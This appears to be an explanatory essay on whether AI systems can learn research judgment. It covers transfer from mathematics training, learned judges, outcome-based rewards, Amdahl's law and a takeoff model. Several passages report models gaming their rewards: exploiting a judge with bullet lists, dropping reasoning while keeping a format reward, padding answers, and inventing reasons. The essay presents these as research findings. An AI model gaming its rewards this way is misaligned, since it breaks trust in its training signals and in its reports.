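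Chat scores depended heavily on both the prompts and the reward. Training on checked mathematics improved chat scores 45% as much as training directly on chat did, but more checkable data didn't seem to help further. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many web questions with checked answers, scored only 30.3%. Using the learned judge on mathematics problems added just 4.4 points, probably because one correct solution to a competition problem is much like another. The judge helped more when the prompts left room for better and worse answers.

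It is less clear what the mathematics training transferred. On another chat test, the model hit the length limit in about a quarter of its responses before training on checked mathematics and in 3% afterward. Some of the improvement from 4.3% to 29.9% may come from learning to finish an answer, which has little to do with judgment.

A run with a different starting model supports this suspicion. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could already follow instructions, and training it on checked mathematics raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%. Training it on chat with the judge raised the score to 35.1%, so mathematics produced 17% of the gain that chat did. The share was 43% for Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The Llama result is probably the better guide to what a company would gain by adding mathematics training to a model that already answers questions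 competently.

### How good the judge has to be

These results are also evidence that even small learned judges can be useful. The judge in the main runs had eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. When Yin and colleagues used judges with three billion and four billion parameters, the model still scored about 54% on AlpacaEval, far above any run that relied on known answers. With the eight-billion-parameter judge, training on 1,000 chat prompts was enough to reach 34.8%, about the same score as training on 5,000 checked web questions.

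However, the comparison favours the learned judge because its training was close to the test. The judge rewarded responses that people tend to prefer, and AlpacaEval uses another model to pick the response it prefers. When Yin and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash picking the winners, chat training still scored higher than checked mathematics, but the scores changed to 21.9% and 8.9%. The order is therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

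A small judge can still be a good one. Yin and colleagues' smaller judges came from the same family as the large one and were trained on the same preferences. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared judges of differing quality. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 11.5 on three chat tests. Training with the weakest judge raised this only to 14.8, while the two better judges raised it to 35.4 and 39.0. All three judges were built on models of about the same size, so what a judge has learned seems to matter more than its size.

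This is a problem for research, where good preferences are scarce. The first scores that Baig and colleagues collected from safety researchers agreed barely more often than chance, so a judge trained on them would have learned mostly noise.

Yin and colleagues' results also bear on Toner's guess that broad training will make small hand-made sets of examples sufficient elsewhere. If training on mathematics prepares a model to learn other things, it should help the model learn more from the same chat prompts. In one run, Yin and colleagues trained a model on checked mathematics first and on chat afterwards. It scored 48.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on chat alone, and the two were about level on the other chat test. Its MATH500 score of 83.2% was the best of all the small Qwen models. The run wasn't designed to test Toner's guess, which concerns much larger models,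 but it showed no sign that mathematics made chat easier to learn.

The study used only small models that gave a single reply without extended thinking. Giving a teacher a pleasant, helpful answer is also very different from deciding well which experiment deserves a month of computing time.

### Other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, rewarding correct answers. The model's score rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming problems. It also improved on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation.

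They summarise transfer with an index. For each group of tests, $\Delta R$ is the average relative gain, meaning the rise in the score divided by the starting score. The index for the tests that need little reasoning is

$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

The result was 29, so relative gains on these tests were a little under a third of those in mathematics. But relative gains are large when the starting score is low. The score on conversational questions rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a gain of 182%, while the score on instruction-following rose from 69.2% to 70.0%, a gain of 1%. The conversational test accounts for almost nine tenths of the total gain on the four tests.

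In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer. They compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. One model trained on code gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it. Since these models differed in many other ways, Hu and colleagues also trained a small model separately on mathematics, on code, and on questions requiring knowledge of fields such as law or medicine. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine.

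The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained, while Hu and colleagues' small model had already learned to reason step by step by imitating DeepSeek-R1. A model that hasn't yet learned to answer questions properly can learn this from training on mathematics and improve at almost everything, so a model that already has this skill has less to gain. Yin and colleagues' result with Llama fits this explanation. Size could also matter, since Huan and colleagues' model had 14 billion parameters and Hu and colleagues' had 1.5 billion.

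The two studies with separate training runs do agree that transfer was stronger in one direction. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, training on knowledge questions improved performance on mathematics and code, but training on mathematics and code didn't improve performance on knowledge questions. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with chat in place of knowledge questions. If this holds generally, a company that trains only on the tasks that are easiest to check, such as mathematics and code, will get the least transfer to other tasks.

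The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) gives another reason why transfer is uneven. It attributes the strong transfer among mathematics, code and science to the large amount of text about them in pretraining data, and reports very little benefit in areas with less text, such as abstract logic. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining. However, even the hardest subjects in these studies had answers decided in advance, including law, where exam questions may call for interpretation.

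### Agents on longer tasks

Research takes many steps, so tests of agents should be more relevant than tests that ask for single answers. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four simulated environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When the model had already seen demonstrations, training in one environment made it worse in all three others. Household training, for example, raised success in the household by 61 percentage points but reduced it in the laboratory from 18% to 10%, even though the two involve similar actions.

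The damage depended on the design of the training. Training on Sokoban, the most abstract environment, did less harm than training on the realistic household. Liu and colleagues think this is because Sokoban requires longer plans and gives the agent more information to sort through. They tested part of this explanation by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the shop, the household and Sokoban. Agents trained this way usually did better in unfamiliar environments. Making the agent think step by step during training also helped preserve its other skills. Narrow training on checkable tasks can therefore be less harmful than the first results suggest, though preventing losses is a smaller achievement than producing new skills.

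Two Chinese companies have reported conflicting results on larger models. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a model whose reinforcement learning covered only code and search did not improve on three tests of general tool use, but training on a wide range of artificial agent tasks did raise the scores. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports improvements on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning after agents trained on more than 100,000 programming tasks, with rewards from software tests.

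Both companies were describing their own products, and neither varied the prompts and the reward separately. Their results may differ because they started from different models or chose different tests. Neither report shows whether judgment transfers, because an agent can learn to use unfamiliar tools without learning which problems are worth solving.

Training on varied tasks seems to be the safer choice. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that practised using tools in simulated settings, with rewards based on rubrics (lists of criteria). The models also improved at mathematics and search, but the training data included 4,000 examples of those tasks, so not all of the improvement was transfer.

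### Greenblatt's account of taste

Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that taste comes mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, though he calls this only "one story". Weak transfer is central to this view. If he is right, taste in fields where companies do little reinforcement learning can improve only about as fast as pretraining does. By his rough estimate of how fast pretraining improves, an advance that takes a year in AI overall would take two or three years in taste.

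The account fits his experience of using agents to automate small projects in AI safety. The biggest obstacle was the agents' poor judgment. They made somewhat bad choices or judged a result to be good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do a project far more thoroughly than necessary, including a lot of low-value work. This way, they completed relatively straightforward research projects that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks. He adds that some of their apparent stupidity may instead come from badly designed training rewards.

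Software doesn't fit this account easily. Companies do a great deal of reinforcement learning on code, but Greenblatt finds that poor taste still limits agents on loosely specified programming tasks and on code quality, probably because software tests don't reward taste. METR's study with maintainers showed that a clumsy solution can pass the same tests as an elegant one. Training in the right field therefore isn't enough if the reward doesn't depend on the quality in question.

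None of the transfer experiments measured taste, so they support Greenblatt's account only indirectly. As he would expect, training on mathematics produced small gains in chat or law. Jaffe and Sherburn's results are harder for his account to explain, since the leading models' ability to choose experiments improved rapidly, possibly without direct training. Greenblatt could reasonably answer that programming and small machine learning experiments belong to the same field, but his account then depends heavily on how fields are divided.

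Greenblatt also thought in spring 2026 that AI was at least several years from using expensive resources more efficiently than top human experts, which he considers equivalent to matching their research taste. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, Claude Opus 5.5 has since outperformed the experts they recruited, though on small tasks with accurate scores. It is still unclear whether skill at choosing experiments that take minutes transfers to experiments that take weeks. Greenblatt allows that this transfer, which would be across scale but within one field, might not be hard to achieve.

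### Judgment from pretraining, imitation and thinking

If Greenblatt is right about pretraining, judgment could improve without any reward on hard-to-check tasks. To predict the next sentence of a research paper well, a model has to learn something about why researchers choose their experiments. Published papers offer limited evidence of this because they mostly describe experiments that worked and leave out the ideas their authors rejected. Greenblatt expects pretraining to advance unusually fast in 2026, partly because companies are using much more computing power. He thinks this may quickly shrink the obstacles he describes.

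Toner argues that pretraining naturally leads towards human-level performance because it teaches a model to reproduce patterns in text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. AlphaZero, for example, became far better at Go than any person by playing against itself. Pretraining could therefore give a model ordinary research judgment without giving it judgment much better than that of the people who wrote the text.

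A company could also train a model to imitate its researchers, as Paleka proposes, but results from imitation vary widely. When Yin and colleagues trained their small model to imitate 5,000 chat conversations from an older collection, its AlpacaEval score fell from 4.3% to 2.6% and its MATH500 score from 71.6% to 46.2%. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a different base model to imitate about 6,000 responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 1.7% to 26.8%. The quality of the examples is an obvious explanation for the contrast, though the models and the evaluation also differed. Researchers' recorded decisions would include many poor ones, which a company would have to recognise and remove.

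Imitation can also damage other skills. Huan and colleagues trained one copy of a model with rewards and another to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same mathematics problems. The imitating copy's score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the other copy's stayed at about 70%. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, changed the model's choice of words much less. The words it made more likely were often logical ones, such as "But" and "So", which fits Toner's idea that models learn general habits of reasoning.

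Liu and colleagues found that imitation both helped and hurt their agents. After training on Sokoban, a model that had first seen demonstrations of shopping lost 11% of its success rate at shopping, while a model without the demonstrations lost 56%. But the demonstrations didn't cover Sokoban, and the model that had seen them lost about a third of its success rate at Sokoban when it trained on shopping or household tasks, while the other model lost none. A company that trained a model on its researchers' decisions would therefore have reason to include decisions from many fields.

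Longer thinking is the remaining possibility, but models have to learn how to think usefully about open-ended requests. When Bhaskar and colleagues asked base models with no further training to think before answering, the models' chat scores did not improve. A model trained to imitate examples that included a plan averaged 11.5 on the chat tests, compared with 7.1 for one trained to imitate only the answers. Neither model had yet been trained with rewards from a judge, so this is some evidence that thinking can help without a reward on hard-to-check tasks, although Gemini had written the plans.

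The largest gains came from combining thinking with a learned judge. After training with the judge, a version of Llama that answered directly averaged 35.8, and one that thought first averaged 44.0. By contrast, open models that had learned to think at length about mathematics did poorly on chat and creative writing. This isn't a clean test of reinforcement learning, because several of those models had learned by imitation instead of from rewards, and the models they were compared with had received chat training. Models that answered directly exploited the judge with superficial tricks such as bullet lists, while those that thought first used subtler ways to keep the reader engaged.

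## Whether research judgment can be trained from outcomes

If training on mathematics and code does little to improve research judgment, a company could try to train that judgment directly. AI researchers often argue that this won't work because feedback on research judgment takes extremely long to arrive. Even peer review often fails to show how much an idea will matter, and only years of use by other people can show that. On this view, no learned judge, collection of human preferences or simulated research world can replace those years.

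### Judgments that take hours and judgments that take years

The argument is right about some judgments. The researcher who built a language model for Basque may wait years to learn whether languages with little text were a good topic. But she also had to guess how much the model's error would fall if it trained on the same text four times, and she could test that guess with an experiment within hours. A project involves far more guesses about results than decisions about topics. The results of such experiments can serve as rewards in RLVR, as in the example of a laboratory's old records.

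Slowness is also less of an obstacle for old research, because the outcomes are already known. A company can show a model two papers from 2015 and ask which became more influential. But a current model's training data probably covers what happened next, so the model can answer from memory. Preventing this would require training data that stopped in 2015, which would contain nothing about modern AI. This problem is serious for judgments that take ten years to settle but minor for those that take a few months.

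### Predicting which method wins

Published comparisons between methods provide outcomes that a model can be trained to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The model reads a description of each method, without the results, and predicts which one won on more of the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one method from after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

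With the same search tool but no special training, GPT-4.1 scored 51%. Guessing each answer independently would score only 25%, because the model saw each pair in both orders and had to choose correctly both times. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving consistent answers.

The trained system was compared with people on only 45 pairs, all about language processing. It was right on 29, and the majority vote of five researchers was right on 22. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. In another test, the system correctly predicted 21 of 33 results from unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, though random guessing would do at least that well 8% of the time.

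Wen and colleagues did not need a learned judge to decide which answers were right, but they trained the model by imitation of correct answers, not by reinforcement learning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) compares both methods on an eight-billion-parameter model, using about 11,500 pairs from public leaderboards. Imitation reached 77% accuracy. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of +3 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, reached 71% in the version that also explained its choices coherently. GPT-5 scored 61% without special training.

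The explanations were the weak point. Training against an answer key rewards the right choice whatever the reason for it. In one run, the model stopped reasoning but still received a small reward for using the right format. When Mule and colleagues penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. In another run, it began to write that one idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

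The best version scored 67% on Wen and colleagues' test, but only 49% on leaderboards outside its field, in areas such as speech synthesis and chemistry. GPT-5 scored 46% on the same leaderboards. They included pairs with very small differences, which probably made them harder.

### Failed experiments and small ones

Because published papers leave out most failures, a model could do well on these comparisons by favouring whichever method sounds newer or more elaborate. Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by splitting their pairs according to 289 features, such as mathematical complexity. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser, so it apparently relied partly on these cues. This test can't show how the system would handle the many bad ideas that never reach a paper.

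A company's own records do include failures. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the results of changes that didn't help. Using 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, they put earlier results in the prompt of Claude Opus 5 and asked it to predict the effects of new changes. Adding these results raised the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. On one group of experiments, the weakest of 13 models given earlier results (0.64) slightly outperformed the strongest without them (0.62).

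That improvement required no training, so some of what looks like taste may be knowing how earlier attempts turned out. The improvement also counts against the claim that judgment must come from reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks. Records can also serve as training data. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that learns from every program an automated agent has run and predicts what a new program will output, including the type of error if it crashes.

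However, results from one setting can mislead in another. Wang and colleagues give an example involving Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Changes involving Muon had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple statistical predictor predicted that a variant of it would improve a small model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude predicted almost exactly how much worse without seeing any records, presumably because it understood what the change would do.

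It is much less certain that small experiments can teach a model about large ones. Wang and colleagues' pretraining experiments all used models with between 100 and 190 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards. Records from four experimental settings improved predictions in a fifth, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, but all five settings were of similar size. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, and a predictor trained only on small experiments would have no way to learn this.

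### Citations as a reward

Citations can be used to reward the slower kind of judgment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) does this with a method it calls "reinforcement learning from community feedback". The method uses about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. A model reads both titles and abstracts and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 70% to 83%, slightly above GPT-5.4's. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, after the training period.

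Tong and colleagues trained their model for the task and used pairs with a clear difference in citations, which are easier than a full ranking. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with the earlier test, in which models' rankings of 38 papers bore little resemblance to the citation ranking.

The reward is checkable, but it measures attention. A paper may collect citations because it is right, or because many people were working on its subject when it appeared. Tong and colleagues found that training also improved predictions of reviewers' scores and of attention online, which they take as a sign of general scientific judgment. But a model that had learned which subjects are fashionable would probably improve on those measures too. When they compared papers linked to the same academic, and papers on closely matched topics, the gains of 8 to 12 percentage points remained, so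 fame and broad topic can't fully explain them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a paper ahead of its time may have few citations when the data are collected, in which case training would teach the model to reject it.

### From choosing to proposing

All these rewards train a model to choose between ideas that already exist. To train a model to propose ideas, Tong and colleagues used their citation predictor as a learned judge. The model reads a paper and writes a group of $G$ follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea earns the share of comparisons it wins:

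$$r_i = \frac{\text{wins of idea } i}{G-1}$$

In a group of five ideas, one that beats three of the others earns 0.75. Three other language models preferred the 30-billion-parameter model's ideas after training to its earlier ones in 81.5% of cases. But when Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the figure was still 73%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, nearly three quarters of the gain didn't depend on citation data.

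Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The judge was trained on abstracts of finished papers, which describe what researchers found, but a model writing an abstract for an untested idea can make up the results. An idea that would fail in practice can therefore get the top score. Human reviewers had already overrated untested AI-generated ideas in much the same way.

The judge might be unnecessary if practice at choosing good answers also made a model better at producing them. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* reports some evidence of this for chat and writing. The Baidu researchers made about 20,000 questions, each with one response that people or models had preferred and one they had rejected. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these questions scored an average of 3.3 points higher across seven tests than one trained entirely with a learned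 judge.

The researchers still used a learned judge on a small set of ordinary prompts, because training only on multiple-choice questions made the model's own responses very short. For research, results could replace preferences as the answer key, as they do in the tests of competing methods. Wen and colleagues suggest using their predictor to reward models that propose ideas, as do Mule and colleagues, but neither group tried it. When Si and colleagues rewarded proposed ideas based on the results of real experiments, the average idea improved but the best ones did not.

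### Reproducing a published experiment

Research judgment also includes deciding how to carry out an experiment when the instructions leave gaps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) created Replica, a collection of 310 such tasks drawn from 100 papers. For each task, they removed a figure from a paper and asked an agent to reproduce the experiment behind it. The agent has one hour and a seventh of a graphics processor, which is often too little for the original experiment, so it has to decide what it can shrink or leave out without defeating the experiment's purpose.

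The missing figure is not enough to grade the work, because an agent could draw the right curve without doing the experiment, and an honest small experiment might produce a different curve. Falck and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 write a rubric for each task. A coding agent based on GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to inspect the work and can rerun the code. It scores resemblance to the figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget, and honesty, and the average score is the reward. The judge is still a learned model, but it has far more evidence than one that only reads a proposal.

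With these rewards, Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that delegates programming to a separate coding agent. It outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it had trained on, and on 60% of new tasks from papers that apply AI to science. In one attempt, when a small network failed to learn a timing task, the coding agent tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. This kind of judgment is useful because a network with hand-set parameters would not have shown whether networks can learn the task.

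The judge that produced these scores was also used to train Faraday, so its agreement with people matters. Falck and colleagues report agreement as a correlation between rankings. Ignoring ties, their figures imply that the judge and a human expert put two attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 65% for two experts. Two runs of the judge gave the same order 83% of the time. The researchers chose tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks.

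Consistency helps training by reducing noise, but a model can learn to exploit an error that the judge makes every time, whereas random errors partly cancel out over many attempts. In a separate comparison, experts preferred Faraday's work to that of both competitors in 29 of 41 cases. However, Falck and colleagues had chosen cases in which the judge rated Faraday's work much higher, so the result doesn't show that experts would prefer it on average.

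### What a reward costs

Suppose a company sets aside a million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on a graphics processor) for experiments whose results will serve as rewards. It gets a million rewards if each experiment takes one GPU-hour, but only a hundred if each takes 10,000.

Each training step needs many rewards. Falck and colleagues used 80 per step, from eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The table applies that number to the two imaginary experiments and to some real ones. It treats all processors as equal and leaves out the computation needed to run the model being trained.

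| Experiment | GPU-hours each | Rewards | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Replica task, at most | 0.14 | 7,000,000 | 87,500 |
| Imaginary small experiment | 1 | 1,000,000 | 12,500 |
| Pretraining a 100-million-parameter model, average from Wang and colleagues | 18 | 56,000 | 700 |
| Reinforcement learning on code with a 7-billion-parameter model, average from Wang and colleagues | 407 | 2,460 | 31 |
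| Imaginary large experiment | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

Faraday's training lasted at least 461 steps, or about 37,000 attempts if every step was the same size. The experiments would have taken at most 5,300 GPU-hours in total. If each experiment took 10,000 GPU-hours, the same number of attempts would take about 370 million GPU-hours.

The large experiment can finish in ten hours on 1,000 processors, far less than the years in the long-feedback argument. For judgments about large training runs, the obstacle is mostly the price of the experiments.

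A company can get more training from each experimental result by reusing it. A hundred comparable experiments make 4,950 pairs, and a model can practise predicting which experiment in each pair did better many times. The pairs still contain information from only a hundred experiments, so the model may memorise the results. Reuse also works only for training prediction, because if the model proposes a new experiment, someone has to run it before the model can be rewarded.

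Stopping bad experiments early saves some of their cost. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could forecast the rest of a real training run from its first 20%. On a scale where repeating the last value scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, the best language model scored 0.66 on the smooth error curves of ordinary training, and a curve-fitting program given no information about the experiment scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the curve-fitting program 0.13. A nine-billion-parameter model trained on public logs did worse on the noisy curves but matched the best language model on the smooth ones, so models can learn this skill from records.

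In a pilot test, continuing only the runs that GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts favoured used at least a third less compute than continuing the current leaders, and achieved nearly the best final result. This saving is worthwhile but small next to a 10,000-fold difference in cost. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail, which is what a researcher most needs to know when deciding whether to stop one.

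A cheaper option is to skip the experiment and reward the model based on its predicted result. Wang and colleagues mention other researchers who already train research agents this way. The predictor is still a learned judge, but it learned from results instead of opinions. A model in training could raise its reward by proposing experiments for which the predictor is too optimistic. The company would have to keep running some of the proposed experiments to notice this.

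### How much of taste outcomes can cover

Outcomes are best suited to training models to predict the results of small experiments. Each prediction can be checked directly against the result, old results can be reused, and the experiments here show that models can learn from them. The same is true of choosing between two methods when they share a goal that a benchmark measures. A company with a large archive of its own experiments could probably train much of this part of research taste without a learned judge.

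Choosing which experiment to run is harder to reward, because the best experiment isn't always the one with the best result. A failure can show that a whole approach is hopeless and save months of work. Rewarding a model only when its idea works doesn't train it to propose such experiments. To reward the choice properly, the company would need to know what the researchers did next and what they would have done without the experiment. Small projects with a final score avoid this problem, since a useful early failure leads to a better final score, but the company must run a whole project to get one reward.

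Companies will never have enough outcomes from full-scale training runs to train on directly. A company has to hope that judgment learned from small experiments transfers to large runs, or use a predictor whose errors it can rarely check. For research directions, the available outcomes are citations and similar signs of attention, which arrive late and reward popularity. Some disagreements, such as those in the TASTE study, are about how much weight to give importance, novelty and the chance of success, rather than about outcomes. Someone has to choose those weights before any result can be used as a reward, and one way to do so is to train a judge on people's preferences.

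## How much the uncheckable part of research slows the whole

If companies never find a good way to train the parts of research taste that can't be rewarded based on outcomes, such as choosing research directions, the delay to transformative AI would depend on how much of the work those parts make up and whether doing more of everything else can compensate.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Let the job take people a time $T$, and let AI do a share $s$ of it $k$ times as fast. That share now takes $sT/k$, while the rest still takes $(1-s)T$. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

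$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If a research project would take humans ten years, and AI does the checkable 80% of it ten times as fast, that part shrinks from eight years to 0.8. The other two years don't change, so the total is 2.8 years, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. If AI were ten times as fast at everything, the project would take one year, so the uncheckable part causes a delay of 1.8 years. If only half the work is checkable, the project takes 5.5 years and the delay is 4.5 years.

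In general the delay is

$$T\,(1-s)\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Once $k$ is large, making AI even faster at the checkable part achieves little. With 80% checkable, an infinitely fast AI would only reduce the total from 2.8 years to 2. The checkable share matters much more:

| Checkable share | Time for ten years of research, with $k = 10$ | Delay | Speed-up with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
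| 50% | 5.5 years | 4.5 years | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 5 |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 0.9 years | 10 |
| 99% | 1.1 years | about a month | 100 |

If "barely delay" means less than six months, about 95% of the work has to be checkable. That figure depends on several assumptions, including that ten years of research remain. Nobody knows whether that is true, and the delay grows in proportion to the number of years.

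The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the uncheckable part, which is too pessimistic. If AI doubles the speed of that part, the research takes 1.8 years instead of 2.8, and the delay falls to 0.8 years. The checkable share may also grow. If it rises from 80% to 95% after the first year, the research takes 1.9 years in total.

More fundamentally, the formula measures only time, not quality. Owen's interviewees described planning as extremely important but didn't seem to spend much time on it. If planning takes 5% of the time, Amdahl's law gives a delay of about five months, but a bad plan can waste the other 95%. Planning could also delay research less than the formula implies, because a laboratory where engineering took very little effort might change its methods to need less planning.

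### Newman's objection to *AI 2027*

Amdahl's law is most restrictive when the predicted speed-up is enormous. The best-known prediction of this kind is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. *AI 2027* estimates that people working without AI, and without more computing power, would need more than a century to get from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence. It then assumes that AI would speed up this work by a factor of 5 at the start, rising through 25 and 250 to 2,000.

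Steve Newman argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups are possible only if nearly every activity speeds up. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is no real help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research as a whole can't go more than 100 times as fast.

The forecasters had anticipated a simpler version of this objection. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments very well but doesn't speed up running them, which takes half of researchers' time. Saving time on everything else could at most double the pace of research, but the pace could more than double if researchers also learned much more from each experiment. Newman accepts that better choices can compensate for some slow steps. He doubts that this works for every activity, and he expected AI to learn to choose experiments well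 only long after it had learned to run them.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that Newman had misread the milestones. The scenario's "superhuman AI researcher" is defined as at least as good as the best people at anything that would otherwise hold research back. Even if it only matches people at the ten hard activities, it does them 30 times as fast, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. Newman conceded the point about definitions but thought the scenario allowed unreasonably little time to build such an AI. It estimated that going from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take 1.5 to 10 years without AI help.

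Greenblatt's reply is convincing about an AI that already matches people at everything, but it doesn't apply to one that writes superb code and has poor research taste. Newman's limit still applies to that AI, unless a lot of mediocre research can replace a smaller amount of good research.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a different reason to expect little delay. He argued that a coding project that takes months may be easy to check at the end, but most of its intermediate steps are not, so training an AI to do it should be about as hard as training it for vaguer work. AIs would then become good at coding and at judgment at nearly the same time. The large projects of 2026 are partial evidence against this. Agents did months of work on them because the tests also checked the intermediate steps, so an AI can become very good at one kind of long project while its judgment is still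 weaker.

### Taste as a multiplier

Some of the same forecasters later built a model that treats taste separately. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) counts learning from experiments as part of taste, along with choosing them. The model, known as the AI Futures Model, multiplies taste $T$ by experiment throughput $X$ to get research effort:

$$RE = T \times X$$

The median researcher has a taste of 1. Someone with a taste of 2 gets twice as much research effort out of the same throughput. The model assumes that human taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, on which the best researcher in a thousand, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. An AI's taste is

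$$T_{\text{AI}} = 3.7^{\,z/3.1}, \qquad z = r \log E + c$$

Here $z$ is the AI's position on the human scale, in standard deviations. $E$ is the computing power used to train it, adjusted for software efficiency, and $r$ sets how quickly taste improves as $E$ grows. An AI at $z = -1.6$, around the 5th percentile of researchers, has a taste of about 0.5.

On these numbers taste varies surprisingly little, since even a very poor researcher is half as good as the median one. Greenblatt guessed in his discussion with Newman that the median employee of an AI company was probably ten times worse at using computing power than the best, which implies a much wider range. If the figure of 3.7 were 10, the researcher in the bottom twentieth would have a taste of about 0.3. The evidence is thin, since the forecasters have checked the shape of their curve against a survey with only 12 responses.

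Throughput depends on computing power for experiments, $C$, and coding labour, $L$:

$$X = \left(\alpha C^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Both $C$ and $L$ already include diminishing returns. By default, a hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much. The weight $\alpha$ sets the importance of computing power, and $\rho$ sets how easily labour can replace it. With $C = 1$, $L = k$, $\alpha = 1-s$ and $\rho = -1$, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Replacement is easier the closer $\rho$ is to zero, and the model's median estimate of $\rho$ is −0.155.

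This choice makes little difference to small speed-ups and an enormous difference to large ones. The following table shows throughput if computing power stays at 1 and both inputs have equal weight:

| Coding labour ($L$) | Throughput with $\rho = -1$ | Throughput with $\rho = -0.155$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 87 |

Nobody has observed a laboratory with unlimited coding labour, so how much it would speed up research is largely a guess. The forecasters' 90% interval is a factor of 2 to 201.

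Finally, research effort improves the efficiency of the software, $S$:

$$\dot{S} = S^{1-\beta} \times RE$$

$\dot{S}$ is the rate at which efficiency rises, and $\beta$ sets how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. Unlike Amdahl's law, the model contains a feedback loop: more efficient software increases $E$, which improves the AI's taste, which increases research effort again.

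### When quantity makes up for taste

In this model, a laboratory can make up for poor taste by running more experiments. If its AI has a taste of 0.5 but raises throughput to 4, research effort is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, twice that of the median researcher working alone. But if scarce computing power limits throughput to 1.5, research effort is only 0.75, and the laboratory would do better if people made the choices.

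The forecasters think unlimited coding labour could multiply throughput by 2 to 201. A taste of 0.5 could therefore cancel the whole gain or leave research about 100 times as fast as before. They expect further coding automation to matter less and less as computing power for experiments becomes the limit.

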